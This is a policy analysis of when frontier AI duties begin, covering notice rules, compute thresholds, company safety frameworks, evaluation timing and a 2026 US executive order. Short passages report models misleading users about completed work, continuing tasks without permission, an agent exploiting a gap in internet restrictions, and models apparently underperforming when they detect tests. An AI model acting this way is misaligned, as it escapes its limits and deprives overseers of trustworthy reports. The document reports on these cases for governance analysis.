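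Deployment still affects how long audit reports must be kept. DLA Piper reports that a developer must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. If a company stopped selling its models but kept them for its own use, the five years would apparently start while it was still using them.

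## Duties that begin with a plan or the start of training

Illinois's auditors will examine what a company did with its models over the past year, but other officials and lawmakers have tried to start duties when a company only plans to train a model or has just begun. A notice at that stage can give a government months of warning, though the developer can't yet say much about the model. President Biden ordered such notices in 2023, in an order that lasted until January 2025. California's governor vetoed a stronger scheme in 2024. The EU's notification rule and one definition in California's SB 53 are still in force.

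### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models (Federal Register, 2023). These are, roughly, large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security.

A company had to report "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the weights of its models and how it secured those weights. The duty to report test results covered only a "developed" model, so a company with only a plan did not have to report any.

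Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order's reporting duty applied to "any model that was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Under a literal reading, a company planning its first such model had nothing to report. The department seems to have read the duty more broadly, since on 26 January 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models.

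Anyone who acquired a computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. Few people would buy such a cluster without planning a large training run, so these reports gave the government a second way to learn of such plans. The order also directed the department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train a large model.

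### The six-month look-ahead

In September 2024 the Bureau proposed a permanent system (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have to notify the Bureau if it is conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or "plans, within six months," to conduct one. The same would apply to acquiring a large cluster. This wording closed the gap in the order by covering runs that had not started.

Notices would be due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, and each would cover the following six months. The developer in the earlier example, which signs a contract with a bank on 1 March and starts training on 1 June, would have to include the run in its April notice, or in its January notice if it had already planned the run by then. A company that plans well ahead would therefore give three to six months' warning.

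A company that decides late would give much less warning. If it decided on the run on 20 April, its next notice would be due on 15 July, six weeks after training began. The proposed rule didn't define "plans", so a company might also claim that it was only considering a run until the day training started. A sensible reading is that a plan exists once somebody with authority has committed money or chips to the run. The Bureau could then compare the company's notice with the reports on clusters.

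After a notice, the Bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would then have to file every quarter until it had reported seven quarters in a row with nothing to declare. The Bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies shared those hours equally, each would spend about 330 hours a year, which is very little compared with the work of training a frontier model.

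The Bureau wrote its proposal to carry out Biden's order. President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.

### SB 1047: one set of duties before training, another before use

In 2024, California's legislature went beyond notices with a bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million (reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). The developer would calculate the cost from cloud prices at the start of training, so later price changes would not affect whether the bill applied. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million, so the bill might not have covered some runs just above the compute threshold.

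"Before beginning to initially train" such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly, including by stopping training. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test the model and under what conditions it would shut the model down.

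A second set of duties applied before the developer used the model for anything "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation of the covered model", or made it available to others. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If the risk was still unreasonable, it could not use or release the model. Using the model for ordinary staff work would have triggered these duties, and using it to build its successor probably would have too, as under New York's December text.

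This division suits what a developer knows at each point, but some early duties were hard to meet when the model was only a plan. The security measures had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", and nobody knows those risks well before training. A cautious company would have had to prepare for the most dangerous model it thought the run could produce.

The bill also used cloud companies to detect training plans. It required the operator of a large computing cluster to assess whether a customer buying enough computing power "intends to utilize the computing cluster to train a covered model". The operator also had to record the customer's identity and business purpose, and be able to shut down the computing resources the customer was using.

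The Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a developer's first violation, but only if the violation caused harm or theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that trained without a protocol and did no damage would mainly have risked a court order.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered it too burdensome for developers, according to *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. SB 53 dropped many of the stricter requirements, including those on safety before training, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm ZwillGen. It also largely lets the company decide its own standard of security.

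### The EU's two weeks and California's first day of training

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the two-week period for notifying the Commission can start before a model reaches 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the period starts once "it becomes known" that the model will reach that threshold.

The article doesn't specify who has to know, or how certain they must be. The Act's Recital 112 makes it difficult for a provider to argue that nobody knows until the compute has been used. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, it says that training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". If the developer in the example finishes its recipe on 1 May and has reserved its chips by then, it should probably notify the Commission by 15 May, whereas the US proposal would have let it wait for the next quarterly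 date. But the duty falls on providers, and it is again unclear when a company that keeps its model in-house becomes one.

SB 53's duties start slightly later. In AGORA's copy of the statute, a company that "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations to train a model becomes a frontier developer only once it has "initiated the training" of that model. The statute doesn't say whether small trial runs count as initiating training.

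If a company with enough revenue to count as large starts its first frontier training run on 1 June, it becomes a large frontier developer that day. It must then have a published safety framework, with no grace period under the statute. A smaller company that starts training takes on little more than a duty to report critical incidents and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The statute also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, much as Biden's order did. Read literally, this means a half-trained model is not yet a frontier model, so an incident involving it might not have to be reported. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would make it impossible to "initiate" the training of a frontier model. The legislature could remove the doubt by adding "or that the developer intends to train" to the definition.

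### Calculating the crossing date

A developer can work out before it starts whether a run will pass a compute threshold, and roughly when. A common rule of thumb for the main training run of a standard language model is:

total operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 10^12 weights on 5 × 10^13 tokens (word fragments in the training data) takes about 3 × 10^26 operations. The developer has to choose the number of weights and tokens before training begins, so it already knows that the run will pass 10^26 operations if it finishes.

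The date depends on the cluster. Suppose the developer uses one with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, the size at which Biden's order required a report. That is about 320,000 of the A100 chips that Heim and Koessler used in their calculation. No cluster trains at its peak speed all the time, because chips wait for data and for each other. Assume that it manages 40% of its peak on average. Then:

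time to cross = 10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A run that starts at midnight on 1 June would therefore cross late on 29 June. Different assumptions about utilisation change the dates but not the fact that it crosses:

| Average utilisation | Passes 10^25 (EU) | Passes 10^26 (California) | Reaches 3 × 10^26 and ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 June | 9 July | 24 September |
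| 40% | 3 June | 29 June | 26 August |
| 50% | 3 June | 24 June | 9 August |

Breakdowns would add some days, but the developer would have to abandon the run about a third of the way through to stay below 10^26. Even then, the run would have passed the EU threshold within its first week. A company that planned this run could hardly claim to be surprised that it crossed these thresholds.

The answer is less certain when the plan is close to the threshold. Suppose a company budgets 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and between 0.5 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total could be from 9.5 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26, and the company may not know the total until the model is nearly finished. SB 53 adds the two stages together. The Commerce Department's proposal applied to a "training run" above 10^26, which a company might have read as counting each stage separately. A rule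 could avoid most of these disputes by requiring a short notice for any plan above, say, half the threshold.

### What a developer can do with only a plan

A plan contains enough information for a notice, because the government only needs to know that a large training run is coming, when it will happen and on which cluster. The plan need not be as complete as the drawings that made Pfaff's socket ready for patenting.

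Security duties can also begin at this stage. Just as inspectors can review a reactor's safeguards before construction, they can review an AI company's in advance, including who has access to the cluster and how the company vets its staff.

The developer can also commit to an evaluation schedule that names the checkpoints it will test, the tests it will run, the outside evaluators and the weeks they will have. This commitment is more useful before training than after it, when a developer close to launch may be tempted to cut testing short. Early notice also helps evaluators plan. If the developer tells a government testing institute in May that training will end in late August, the institute can have staff available in September.

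A developer can't report on a model's capabilities when the model is still only a plan. If a rule requires a capabilities report before training, the developer can only predict what the model will be able to do, so the rule should call the report a forecast.

### Forecasts that others can check

A forecast can still be useful if the developer states it before training and someone compares it with the results. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes this as part of a wider exchange of information. He starts from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess risks across a model's lifecycle, including "as appropriate, before and during training".

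Under his proposal, a company would state how capable it expects the model to be and whether the model is likely to approach one of the company's risk thresholds. It would also give the expected dates and compute, describe the training data and name the groups that will test the model. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships between compute, the amount of data and a model's performance, known as scaling laws, so a government could check whether the figures are consistent before the run begins. If a company reported a huge run on a lot of data but expected hardly any improvement, officials would have reason to ask why.

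After training, others could compare the forecast with the test results, and the promised evaluations with those that took place. Belfield suggests that this would also expose companies whose statements were too vague to check. He would let a company state its forecast using the levels in its own safety framework, but these levels are broad, and the company can redefine them.

A better forecast would name a test and a probability. For example, a developer might state in May that its model has a 20% chance of completing a particular simulated network attack in at least half of its attempts. If the model does so in September, the forecast may still have been sound, since events with a 20% chance happen fairly often. But if the developer gives ten such results a 20% chance each and six occur, when about two should have, it has probably been underestimating its models. The ten forecasts should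 be spread over several models, because one unexpectedly strong model could produce many of the results by itself.

If a high forecast brought extra duties, companies would have a reason to forecast low. If the law punished only forecasts that turned out too low, companies would warn of every danger every time, and officials would learn nothing from the warnings. It seems better to publish each company's record of errors in both directions and to base the model's safeguards on actual test results.

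### Objections to acting on a plan

A company may double the size of a run, switch to a new method or cancel the model after it has reported its plan, which leaves the government with an outdated notice. This is a good reason not to approve a model based on its plan, but a weaker reason not to collect the plan if the company has to correct it. Biden's order required information "on an ongoing basis", and the Bureau's quarterly notices would have included changes. Quarterly corrections may be too slow for a run that lasts 87 days, so a rule could also require an update within a few days if the planned compute rises by, say, 25% or the start date moves by more than a month.

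Belfield acknowledges that some surprises will remain, because scaling laws are not exact. He would therefore have companies explain before training how they will monitor the model's capabilities and risks during the run.

Trade secrets are a more serious problem. A notice could reveal to competitors when a company will launch its next model, how capable it might be and what it cost. Training data is especially sensitive, partly because companies pay for exclusive material and partly because disclosure could show that they copied protected works, as critics allege. Belfield proposes that companies give full details to their home governments and publish less. For example, a company might announce that its security meets its commitments but tell only the government exactly which protections it has in place.

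The US rules had similar limits. The Bureau would have treated everything it received as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which allows disclosure only if the President decides that secrecy would harm national defence. SB 1047 let companies redact trade secrets from the published protocol but gave the Attorney General access to the full text on request.

Confidentiality protects a company from its competitors only if the government keeps the files safe. A list of every large training run, with its location and defences, would be a valuable target for foreign spies. The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. A first notice could reasonably leave out the details of a company's defences, which inspectors could examine at the company's offices.

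Critics also object that compute is a poor guide to capability. Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in ability, and better methods let developers get the same ability from less compute. A small model trained on biological data may be more dangerous in that field than a large general one, which is presumably why Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower for such models. A plan-based duty that relies on a threshold of 10^26 operations will miss some dangerous models.

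The EU has a partial remedy, because the Commission can designate a model as presenting systemic risk on criteria other than compute. But this would usually require evidence about the model that seldom exists before training. At the planning stage, compute is one of the few things a company can calculate and an outsider can check.

How much the errors matter depends on the duty. If a harmless model passes the threshold, a duty to notify wastes a few hours of its developer's time, but a duty to wait for permission could delay it by months. The number of notices will also grow. Baker Botts cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. An office could probably read 200 short notices but could not investigate 200 models in depth, so it would need the forecasts, and later the test results, to choose which ones to investigate.

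## Evaluation before, during and after training: the developers' own rules

A regulator that receives 200 training notices a year needs test results to decide which models to examine, and most of those results come from the developers. Developers also largely decide when to test, both in their own safety frameworks and under the EU's Code of Practice. If a duty began when a developer finished its evaluation, the duty's start date would depend on the company the law was meant to regulate.

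In an early comparison of three companies' policies, METR found that the companies typically planned to test models during training, before deployment and after deployment. METR argued separately in 2025 that models can be dangerous before release, because someone may steal them, employees may misuse them or the models may pursue goals nobody intended. By this argument, a company should test a model before its staff start using it, and preferably during training too.

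### The frameworks in force

Anthropic now schedules its risk reporting mainly by date. The 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models, as well as any in-house model that Anthropic considers significantly riskier than those in an earlier report because it might sabotage important work or automate AI research. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered automatically. The report gives each model's test results and safeguards, and the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks.

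Under this schedule, staff can have a new model for months before a report covers it. The policy lets a report describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic published a report on 1 January that described its models as of 2 December, a model that staff got on 3 December might not appear in a report until 1 July, almost seven months later.

If Anthropic determines that a model it uses in-house could pose significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days. The 30 days run from that determination, however long staff have been using the model. The next Risk Report must then discuss whether the decision to use the model in-house still looks reasonable.

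Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy. It had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The new policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Under the new policy, a model is "highly capable" if it could, roughly, replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic now promises to delay such a model only if the company is clearly ahead or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

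Test results also determine a model's protections less directly than before. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a capability threshold needed a defined level of protection. Now Anthropic's staff write an argument about the risk, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is adequate. The website AI for Less Suffering quotes Anthropic's explanation that fixed capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

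OpenAI ties its checks to a model's progress instead. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company post from 18 November 2026, describes three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests a model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally outsiders get access. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage, so OpenAI has promised a check before staff use, which California's law doesn't require.

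Some duties can start even earlier. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the more dangerous "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, whatever the company's plans for release. In August 2026, OpenAI applied its strictest security to work on its Astra models because it had concluded that they *might* be Critical.

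OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU law, is narrower. It covers externally deployed models, and in-house models only "in some cases", for the risk that they get around oversight. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework, so a promise that OpenAI makes only in a blog post may be harder to enforce.

Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", test results that suggest a model may be close to a dangerous capability. When a model reaches one, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to a passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies. In September 2025 the company extended its pre-launch safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

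Outsiders can learn a little about these internal checks from system cards. Anthropic described its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview in some detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment, but it fills less than one of the document's more than 70 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has a similar section. According to the blogger thezvi's summary of that section in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, staff have been using the models under controls similar to those for customers. A regulator would also want the dates of the review and of first use, to check that the review came first.

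### Testing at intervals of compute

The first frameworks tied tests to increases in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method gets the same performance from half the operations, it doubles the effective compute of a run. The forum summary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI's first framework required tests at least every time effective compute doubled. Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase, and in 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase.

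Testing at shorter intervals is safer if dangerous abilities can appear suddenly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its instructions, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. If another ability emerged over a threefold increase, a developer that tested after every fourfold increase could miss it until later in the run.

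The earlier example of a run from 1 June to 26 August shows how much the interval matters. Suppose the developer last tested a model trained with 10^25 operations and has not changed its methods since.

| Test after each | Dates of tests during the run | Days from the last of these to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 6, 12 and 24 June, 17 July | About 40 |
| Fourfold increase | 12 June, 17 July | About 40 |
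| Sixfold increase | 18 June | About 69 |

Each doubling of compute takes twice as long as the one before, because the cluster works at a constant speed. Even the strictest schedule therefore has four tests in the first seven weeks and none in the last 40 days, when the model is most capable. A compute schedule also needs a maximum number of days between tests.

The companies had practical reasons to move away from fixed intervals. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed tests that it could repeat frequently. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted to test less often. It used to run a full assessment after three months of post-training improvements if compute had not quadrupled first. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because teams were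 spending their time on frequent tests instead of improving the tests.

### One model, two scores

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how often Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a computer network. In results from April 2026, one checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a later checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10. A law that applied to models with a success rate of at least half would have covered only the later checkpoint, although both had the same name.

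Ten attempts are too few to show how much the model improved. If both checkpoints were equally capable, and together succeeded 9 times in 20, the later one would get six or more of those successes about 18% of the time. With 100 attempts each, results of 30 and 60 would leave very little doubt that the later checkpoint was more capable. A law that used such a test would have to specify the number of attempts, because a developer near the line could otherwise run only ten and rely on chance for a favourable result.

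The test set-up can matter as much as the checkpoint. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, tested GPT-6 Astra on unfamiliar game-like puzzles, all of which humans can solve. It published two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes each puzzle to the model and returns its moves. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that had OpenAI-designed features for managing the information a model has in view during a long task.

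ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare companies. For a safety duty, the higher score seems more relevant, since a user or thief with the right software could get that performance. Anthropic's October 2024 policy took this approach by requiring testers to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries. But testers can't be sure they have found the best set-up, and someone may build a better one after the evaluation ends.

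### Whether a finished evaluation means a finished model

An evaluation measures how one checkpoint performed with particular tools on particular tasks. Mythos Preview improved between tests, and Astra's score rose by 37 percentage points with a different harness. The end of testing therefore doesn't reliably show that a model has stopped changing.

The tests may also be too short. OpenAI concluded, after the failures that led it to pause staff access to its model for long tasks, that an evaluation should match the length and variety of the model's real work. A developer can't fully do this before anyone has used the model, so some useful tests can exist only after internal deployment begins. OpenAI also found that improving the model's results on tests built from those failures made it safer in use.

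Another problem is that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card as quoted by thezvi. OpenAI's biology tests suggested very little progress since the earlier model, but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model did worse on some tests because it detected that they were tests. The results could also differ because the tests measured different skills, but a regulator still can't take a low score as proof that a model is safe.

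A law could still tie a reporting duty to the end of an evaluation if it defined that event narrowly. A named manager could sign the results for one checkpoint and one set-up, which would start the duty to report them. The results would lapse if the developer trained the model further or gave it significant new tools. The regulator would have a date to work from, and no one would have to decide that the model was complete.

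### GPT-6.1 Astra: trained, tested and never released

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs on its own. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, would continue tasks without asking permission, and could use outside tools even when that was risky. OpenAI said this decision was separate from its pause in training other models, which came after an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot.

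For a rule triggered by release, GPT-6.1 Astra might as well not have existed. Other triggers give different answers:

| Duty | Would this sequence start it? |
|---|---|
| EU notice at 10^25 operations | Yes, if it is a new model. Possibly not, if it is a further version of one already notified |
| California: follow a published safety framework | This already applied to OpenAI before the model existed |
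| California: summarise assessments of internal-use risk | Yes, if staff used it and the company assessed the catastrophic risk |
| California: publish a transparency report | No, unless outsiders had access for more than development or evaluation |
| SB 1047, if it had become law | Yes, before training, and again before any use beyond training or evaluation |
| New York's December 2025 text, had it been in force | Only if staff in New York used it for ordinary work |
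| OpenAI's own safeguards for Critical models | Yes, during development, if it was at that level |

It is also unclear whether the misleading behaviour would count as an incident that OpenAI had to report. California's definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that gives users a false account of its work during internal testing would probably not qualify. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI chose to talk about it.

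A duty that began when pre-release testing ended would have suited this case well. If OpenAI had been required to send its results to a regulator within 15 days of finishing the tests, whether or not it released the model, the regulator would have learned that a newer and more capable model was less honest than its predecessor. However, OpenAI was still investigating the causes when it announced the decision, so it could have argued that its evaluation had not ended.

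The model also remained useful to OpenAI. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company hoped to produce later GPT-6 models through further reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on the same base model. The weights therefore needed as much protection from theft after the cancellation as before. A law that ended a developer's duties when it abandoned a release would remove that protection while the model still existed.

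OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Less than two months earlier, OpenAI had shelved a model partly for dishonesty. GPT-6.2 Astra's dishonesty may well have been milder, but outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI would accept because it hasn't published a threshold.

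### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". A check at that point would have applied to GPT-6.1 Astra whether or not OpenAI meant to release it.

Other safety-critical industries have long used these structured arguments, or safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that AI developers use them when deciding whether to develop a model, as well as whether to deploy one.

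The proposal avoids one difficulty with Mark and Scher's plan, which asks for a safety case before development begins, when there is no model to test yet. The developer usually has a pre-trained model to test by the time reinforcement learning starts, and it can test new checkpoints and revise the safety case as training continues. But the proposal's wording doesn't cover pre-training, so the developer would need other rules to protect the weights during that stage.

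OpenAI's guidelines would have several senior managers review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists the reviewers as the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

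Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example to create training data or grade another model's answers. If a shelved model like GPT-6.1 Astra had graded thousands of answers for its successor, cancelling Astra's release would not undo its influence on the successor.

All the reviewers in this scheme work for the developer, and some of them want the new model. A veto for the head of safety helps only if they can use it without losing their job. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they cannot yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new capabilities bring new and complex behaviour. thezvi thought full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it is now but was not sure it would be enough.

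Some safeguards require substantial resources. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. By November it said that it had introduced safety cases, and that it considered training without live internet access the responsible approach. A company that adopts such safeguards alone may fall behind its competitors. On 1 December the AI-assisted news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reported a proposal to address this problem. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model, but the proposal does not specify the threshold or what counts as passing.

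### Who decides when evaluation begins and ends

A developer can delay or avoid a safety duty that depends on evaluations. If the duty starts when testing ends, the company can add another round of tests and say that it has not finished. If the duty starts only after a dangerous result, the company can test late, use a weak set-up or stop early. A company acting in good faith may also delay the duty, because a team that has found something worrying has good reasons to keep investigating. Staff may go on using the model in the meantime.

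Fixed dates limit how long this can last. A rule could require test results 30 days after staff first use a model and every 90 days after that. A developer with unfinished tests would submit the results it had and say what was missing. Teams may then run the same tests repeatedly instead of improving them, as Anthropic found with its three-month schedule. The rule could reduce this repetition by accepting a short update when neither the model nor its tools had changed much.

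Outside evaluators make it harder for a developer to choose convenient tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research, and Sequitur's result for GPT-6.2 gave readers a reason to question OpenAI's own result. But outsiders can test only the checkpoints they receive. Anthropic's policy requires an external review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees Anthropic, can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to comment within 30 days. A law could go further and let the evaluator choose the checkpoint from the developer's training records.

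A third approach is to apply the strictest duties when an evaluation is missing. If a developer had no signed results 30 days after staff began using a model, it would have to treat the model as Critical until it had them. Delay would then cost the company money, because staff would have to work under tighter restrictions. OpenAI's treatment of Astra in August shows that a developer can apply strict safeguards before its tests are conclusive. The company could still file a quick, shallow evaluation to escape the default, so the law would have to specify the minimum set of tests, the number of attempts and the effort testers must put into set-up. Enforcing the 30-day limit would also require a reliable record of the first day of staff use.

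## The June 2026 US order: government access before trusted partners

Even complete records of staff use are little help to a government that first learns of a model when it launches. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily show the government their most capable models a few weeks before outside partners get them. The timing of the review depends on the developer's release plans. Ten days after the order, the government used a different power, export controls, against a model that Anthropic had already launched.

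### What a developer can do under the order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

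- ask the government whether a model "under development" qualifies
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order sets no minimum stage for asking whether a model qualifies, so a developer could ask when it has only a training plan. But the answer depends on cyber tests, so the NSA could hardly give one before there was a checkpoint to test. The benchmarks are classified, so the developer can't work out the answer in advance the way it can with a compute threshold. The law firm Latham & Watkins therefore expects developers of models with significant cyber capabilities to need to ask.

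### Counting back from a planned date

The 30 days are counted back from the date the developer plans to give other trusted partners access. In the earlier example, training ends on 26 August, a bank's security team gets the model in October and other customers get it on 1 December. If the security team counts as a trusted partner and its access begins on 1 October, the government could have the model from 1 September. If the developer had no early partners, the order's wording would fit less well, because it mentions only release to "other trusted partners" and doesn't define them. Press reports usually describe the period as 30 days before public release, which in this example would move the start of government access to 1 November, two months later.

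If Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April, a 30-day period of government access before the partners' would have begun on 8 March, twelve days after Anthropic's staff started using the model. That would have been too late for the government to examine it before internal deployment.

The planned launch date can also change. If a company brings its launch forward to beat a competitor, "up to 30 days" of government access could shrink to a single day. If the company finds a fault and postpones the launch, the government may spend its 30 days on a version that is never released, and the order does not provide for a second period. A company normally bases its launch date on when it thinks the model will be ready, so the government's access depends on that judgement too.

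One advantage of this trigger over release itself is that a planned release can start the 30-day period even if the company later cancels it. For example, if OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra on 15 October, the government could have had access from 15 September, before OpenAI shelved the model. It isn't public whether OpenAI offered it for review. A model intended only for in-house use has no planned release date, so the 30-day period never starts.

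### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, that draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14. Besides the access period, the only notable change the analysis found in the final order was that agencies must also consult the Secretary of Commerce.

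For Mythos Preview, a 90-day period would have begun on 7 January, almost seven weeks before staff got the model. The longer period could therefore have let the government examine the model before internal deployment. But reviewers might have had only an early checkpoint, and a company's plans are less reliable three months before a launch.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. A developer can therefore proceed even if the reviewers object. A drug company, by contrast, must wait 30 days before its first human trial and stop if the FDA objects. If the reviewers find something alarming, they can start securing government systems, warn the company and ask it to delay.

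However, the clause limits only what officials can do under that section of the order, not their powers under other laws. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, noted that the industry still feared the voluntary system would become mandatory.

### The confidential framework

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Officials presented it to selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, especially for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

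| | Signed order | Framework and briefing, according to Axios' sources |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Version to submit | Not specified | As close to public release as possible |
| Reviewers | The NSA director decides which models qualify | Officials from various parts of the administration |
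| Security | "Appropriate" protection, including against insiders | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |

Reviewers who test a nearly finished version see roughly what customers will get, whereas results from an early checkpoint can mislead. But a company that learns of a serious problem a week before launch has little time to fix it.

Axios does not make clear whether the limits on access apply to the developer's employees or the government's. If they apply to the developer's, the review could interrupt internal use that has been under way for weeks, and the company would have a reason to offer the government fewer than 30 days. If they apply to the government's, they are probably meant to prevent leaks.

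The exclusion of open models may not last. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering including open models.

### GPT-5.6 and Astra

In June, before the framework existed, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed, as Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

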